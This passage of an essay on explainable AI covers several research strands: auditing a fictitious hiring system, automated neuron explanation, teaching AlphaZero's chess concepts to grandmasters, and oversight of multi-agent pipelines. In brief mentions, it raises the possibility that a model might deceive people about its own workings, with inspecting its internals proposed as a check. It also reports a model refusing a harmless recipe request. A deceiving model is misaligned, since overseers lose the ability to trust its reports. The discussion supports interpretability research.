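Boge describes three ways a successful model can help scientists understand a phenomenon. First, they can use explanation methods to find out how the model makes its predictions, then apply its method to the phenomenon themselves. Second, they can find out which variables the model relies on and build another, explanatory model that makes the same predictions. Physicists have begun to do this, for example by converting what a network has learned into a formula people can read, though so far on problems they already understood well. Third, scientists can learn directly from the predictions without explaining the model,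 which Boge expects to give a weaker understanding of the phenomenon.

The hiring system shows that a person can have one of the two kinds of understanding without the other. Anyone who knows the formula understands why the system deducts 15 points for a gap, but hasn't learned whether people with gaps do worse at the job, because somebody at the company may have written the rule out of prejudice. A network that had learned a similar penalty from the records of past employees might be better evidence. But the records would leave out everyone the company had turned away, and managers might have rated the rest unfairly. Sullivan argued in 2019 that a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, rather than the model's complexity, limits our understanding in such cases. A more detailed explanation of the network wouldn't supply that evidence.

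Even in science, then, understanding the AI system is a means to another aim, except for computer scientists who study neural networks as phenomena in their own right.

### An audit of the hiring system

Suppose the auditor, who has never seen the formula, examines the results of 1,000 applicants. The company invited 40% of the applicants without a long gap (360 of 900) and 15% of those with one (15 of 100). Both the numbers and the formula are fictitious.

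Applicants with a gap got interviews at little more than a third of the rate of the others. If the company had promised that no group's rate would fall below half of another's, these figures show that it broke its promise, and no explanation of the system could change that. This supports Krishnan. Even someone who knew the whole formula couldn't have worked out the two rates from it, because those rates also depend on who applied.

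The rates don't show that the gap was the cause, since applicants with gaps might have had lower marks. The auditor can check this by resubmitting the same 100 applications without the gaps. If the system now invites 38 of them, the gap kept 23 people from getting an interview and accounts for 23 of the 25 percentage points between the groups.

It is debatable whether the auditor has found this out without understanding the system. He knows nothing about the weights or the exception for high test marks. But he can say what would have happened to these people if they had had no gap, which is some understanding on an ability account. So the premise that judging requires understanding may hold if this modest kind is enough. The case doesn't support the premise about explanations, however, because the auditor learned this by experimenting.

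The company would need to understand more to repair the system well. Suppose its managers know the rule but not the exception, and lower the pass mark for applicants with gaps from 60 to 45 to offset the 15-point deduction. This works for people with test marks below 80. But an applicant with a gap and marks of 42, 40 and 85 scores 21 + 12 + 17 = 50, because the system deducts nothing. She would now get an interview, while someone with the same marks and no gap wouldn't. The auditor could also misread next year's figures. If more of the applicants with gaps have high test marks, their invitation rate may rise even though nobody has changed the rule.

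Neither the audit nor the formula can show whether the penalty is justified. For that, the company would need evidence about how people with gaps do at work, and someone would have to consider whether the rule treats mothers unfairly even if they do slightly worse on average.

April can use the audit to support a complaint, because it shows that the system puts people with gaps at a disadvantage. But it doesn't show why the system rejected *her*. The system turned down 85 people with gaps, and it would have turned down 62 of them even without the gap. April is one of the other 23, but she can't tell this from the totals. If the auditor gives her the result of her own resubmitted application, she will know that she would have got the interview without the gap. She still won't know that a test mark of 80 would have been enough, so the audit can't help her decide whether to retake the test.

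## Whether the one who understands must be human

A program could repeat the auditor's check every night and identify each applicant who was denied an interview because of the gap rule. A second program could then reverse those rejections. If explanations only serve to correct unfair decisions, perhaps no person needs to understand anything in the process.

Most definitions of explanation name a human audience, but Leue and colleagues write that explainability is the ability to describe a system "to other systems or humans". They aren't consistent, though, because they define understandability as the ability to make a *human* understand, and they count everyone who receives an explanation as a stakeholder, meaning someone with an interest in the matter. A checking program hardly has an interest in April's rejection. Whether it can understand anything depends on the account of understanding.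 On an ability account, it could count as understanding if it passes the same tests as a person.

A more substantive reason to question the word "human" is that large models may work with concepts that people don't have. An accurate explanation in terms of those concepts might then make sense only to another model.

### How one model explains another

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of single neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. In their method, *automated explanation*, researchers record how strongly a neuron responds to each word in many passages. They show some of these records to an explainer model, which writes a short description such as "words about time away from work". A second model, the simulator, uses the description to predict the neuron's response to each word in other passages. The researchers score the description by how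 well these predictions match the neuron's real activity.

The table shows five words from a fictitious passage.

| Word | Real activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| sabbatical | 8 | 9 |
| after | 1 | 0 |
| leave | 9 | 8 |
| returned | 2 | 3 |

A correlation measures how closely the predictions match the activity. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is 0.97.

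This is the forward simulation test with a model in place of the person. A high score shows that the simulator can predict the neuron's activity from the description on the passages tested. But the neuron may also respond to "leave" in "leave the building", and the score won't reflect this if no test passage contains such a phrase. The score also covers only what makes the neuron active, not how it affects the model's output.

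A high score doesn't show that a person could make the same predictions, because the simulator might associate "time away from work" with words that would never occur to a human reader. A low score isn't conclusive either, since a person may understand a description that a weak simulator can't use.

By 2026 some researchers no longer treated the machine reader as a substitute for a human one. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses automated research to develop statistical models that are easy for language models to read. It suggests taking properties that help people, such as relying on few variables, and adapting them to suit language models. Language models also take the tests that measure how readable the statistical models are. Test scores correlated strongly with performance on later tasks, so the tests seem to measure something useful. But the paper concedes that nobody yet knows how well they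 measure what people can interpret, and leaves that to future user studies.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. The overlap may be only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its play.

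Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a vector *v*, a list of numbers that picks out a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had also considered. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of the worse one, they looked for the *v* that

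minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

The condition requires the concept to always be at least as present in the preferred continuation as in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Minimising it makes most of those numbers zero, which removes whatever isn't needed to tell the two continuations apart.

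This produced many useless candidates. Some fitted only one position, and others were concepts that chess players already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore tested first whether another AI could learn each concept. Their student was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version. They trained it on positions that exemplified a concept and tested it on new ones. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The next stage kept only concepts that could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

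All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three stages. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

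| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The changes here follow from the counts, but the paper prints a gain of 6 for the fourth player.) Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 47% afterwards.

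Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, because four people are a small sample. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 when it is calculated across the 13 concepts, so the gain is less certain than it looks. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that anyway. A comparison with random positions would have helped rule this out, but only the AI students had such a comparison.

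The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, although all 13 had passed the test with the AI student. Chance could explain some of the failures, since there were so few puzzles per concept. Still, what one AI can teach another may not always make sense to a person, even a world champion.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The extra move was useful because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, having solved none before.

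Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and that their own descriptions may not fully capture it. The grandmaster had evidently learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves, although nobody could state the concept in full. He was like the careers adviser, who could predict the hiring system but couldn't say how. An ability account would count this as some understanding, but it would be of limited use to someone who had to justify a decision to April.

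### New words and machine teachers

Chess players can learn from positions without a name for what they have learned. In most other fields, people would have to talk about a machine's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this will require new words, both for human concepts that models should learn and for models' concepts that people should learn.

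They think familiar words encourage researchers to see human concepts where there are none. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The model's concept probably differs from the human one in systematic ways, and a new word would remind people to look for the differences. People can also combine new words with old ones, for example by using a new word for the model's concept of a "good" answer to ask for one that is good in that sense but short.

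In a small demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added words to the vocabulary of the language model Gemma. They used pairs of better and worse answers to train the numbers that represent each new word, and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word was meant to convey the human concept of diverse answers. They tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied far more.

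Hewitt and colleagues trained another word, meant to convey which responses Gemma rates as good, on answers that Gemma had scored high or low. When they asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma gave its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. A reader can learn from this that Gemma tends to score refusals low, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether people could learn what the word means.

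They accept that existing words could describe any concept, though perhaps at great length, and that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. If the company told April that its language model had rated her application low in "vorn", she wouldn't know what that meant. To understand it, she would need to see applications with more and less vorn, and to try judging new ones. But the word would at least let her ask whether the company had invited anyone else with as little of it.

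A model could also teach April. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models explain themselves as a good teacher would, by working out over several exchanges what the user knows and has misunderstood. The model would offer information without being asked, which could help people like those in Schmude's interviews, who felt that they were missing something but couldn't say what. If April seemed to think that every long gap lowers a score by 15 points, the model could ask her to predict the score of someone with a test mark of 85.

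Kim and colleagues also value improving human understanding for its own sake, not just as a means to other goals, which is the usual view. They don't want people to fall behind increasingly powerful models. This gives them a reason to keep explaining models to humans even if an AI could do the checking more efficiently.

Kim and colleagues use hypothetical examples and acknowledge several difficulties. The model has to cooperate, so they think that inspecting its internals directly may be better where the stakes are high and the model might deceive people. Even an honest model may be unable to explain its behavior accurately. They suggest that researchers question a model while altering its internal mechanisms, so that they can compare its account with what they observe. The method is also hard to evaluate in a controlled way because the user's replies shape the explanation. Kim and colleagues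 recommend testing whether users can predict the model's judgments on new cases or get better at a task, such as chess. While developing such methods, researchers could use language models in place of human users, which is faster and cheaper. The 13 chess concepts are a reason to check the final result with people.

### Full understanding or useful methods

Researchers who study the insides of models disagree about how much humans should aim to understand. The more ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network completely, so that people know what every mechanism does. The main argument for this, given by Kim and colleagues, is that an exhaustive and precise account would let people reliably detect behaviour such as deception, whereas a partial account may leave out the mechanism responsible.

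Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such an account is feasible for large models, or that it would be enough. Biologists have mapped all the nerve connections of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't meaningfully understand how the whole works. A complete map of a language model could likewise be accurate but useless to a reader, like a printout of the weights.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on machine teachers, argued with colleagues in December 2025 that researchers should judge methods by their usefulness on concrete tasks. At April's company, one task might be to find the applicants whom a language model rejects because of a career gap. Researchers could read the model's internal activity, or they could resubmit the applications without the gaps, as the auditor did. If both methods find the same people, reading the internal activity has added nothing, however much the researchers feel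 they have learned. But it would be useful if it also found applicants whose gaps the model had inferred from a remark in a cover letter.

This standard guards against mistaking a feeling of insight for understanding. Its weakness is that researchers can test a method only on tasks they have thought of and whose correct answers they can recognise. They can plant a fault in a model and see whether the method finds it, but a fault that arises by itself may look quite different.

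Judging methods by their usefulness doesn't ensure that people understand the model. *Agentic-imodels* shows that researchers can now accept a reader's correct answers to questions about a model as evidence that the reader has understood it, and that good answers go together with good performance on other tasks. The reader in that work is a language model. Anyone who wants people to understand the model as well must make that part of the task.

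### Whether explanations can keep up

Before most of this work, Sarkar (2022) argued in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations will probably fail to keep up as models grow more complex. People can take in only a limited amount of information, so explanations of larger models must compress and omit more. People cannot rely on knowing the training data either. Sarkar calculates that 50 people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check the 14 million images in ImageNet, a widely used dataset, at 30 seconds per image. A thousand people would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

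Automated explanation lets models describe a million components, but a person who spent 30 seconds on each description, for eight hours a day, would need almost three years to read them all. Another model could summarise the descriptions, but the summary would lose further detail, and the reader would have to trust that model's choice of what to leave out.

Sarkar's argument is strongest if the aim is to explain everything the model does, but April's question is much narrower. The answer "You would have got an interview with a test mark of 80" is the same length whether the system has three weights or a trillion. It leaves out more of the larger system, but that matters only if some of what it leaves out is relevant to her. However, she tends to be less able to generalise from the answer as the system gets more complex. In a large model, the next applicant may fall under an exception that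 nobody has noticed, so people may still get good answers to single questions while finding it harder to understand the whole system.

Sarkar finds the prospect less alarming than it sounds. An employee doesn't need to know what her neurons were doing to explain that she was late because her bus didn't come. People also use many models for minor tasks where an explanation isn't worth producing. But he expects the same large models to be used for both minor and serious tasks, and customers to prefer a cheaper or better model to a more explainable one. If he is right about the customers, companies won't explain the serious uses well unless somebody requires them to.

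### Understanding shared among people and tools

No single person understands every part of a modern aircraft, but it seems natural to say that its manufacturer does. Chen and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing several kinds of system that might understand something, including a trained model on its own and a model with access to tools or human instructions. A *distributed system* combines models, people or other resources, and may understand something that none of its members understands alone. For example, one can ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

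April's company could be such a system. The developer knows the formula, the personnel director knows the reason for the gap rule, and the auditor knows how it affects different groups. Between them they could answer nearly any question April might ask. If they never talk to each other, the company has the facts but nobody has put them together. On an ability account, the test would be to ask the company a question that requires all three people's knowledge and see whether it answers correctly.

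A language model might connect them. It could read the code, the minutes of old meetings and the audit, and write April a good reply that none of the three could have written. The company and the model together might then understand the hiring system rather well. But if the model combined the facts incorrectly, each of the three might see that their own part was correct and miss the error.

The problem grows when several AI agents act in sequence. Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi point out in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) that most explanation methods were designed for static models, while agents make plans and decisions that build on one another. One agent might summarise April's application, a second score it and a third write to her. A perfect explanation of the second agent wouldn't reveal that the first had left out her parental leave. Zhu and colleagues want oversight at every stage, from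 when an agent forms its goals to when people evaluate the outcome.

Even if a group understands its systems well, accountability still depends on individuals. April can't question a distributed system, so she needs someone who can obtain an answer, recognise a bad one and change the decision. The AI Act's oversight rules likewise assign this work to people. But the hiring manager doesn't have to understand the whole system, as long as she knows what she is relying on.

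Suppose, for example, that a program checks 1,000 rejections for wrongly applied penalties, and 20 of them contain such an error. If the program catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases, it will flag 18 real errors and 49 correct decisions. A manager who doesn't know these rates may look at the first few flags, find nothing wrong and start ignoring the rest. If she knows them, she will expect about three in four flags to be false and check all 67 anyway. She will also realise that the program missed two errors, so she won't tell an applicant that his rejection must be right just because the program didn't flag it.

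She can know all this without understanding how the program works. But she must be able to tell whether the penalty was correct in each of the 67 cases, which requires knowing the gap rule and its exception. If she asks a second program to decide, someone has to know how often that program is wrong. However many programs the company adds, a person eventually has to judge a case on its merits, or nobody will know whether the last program is any good.
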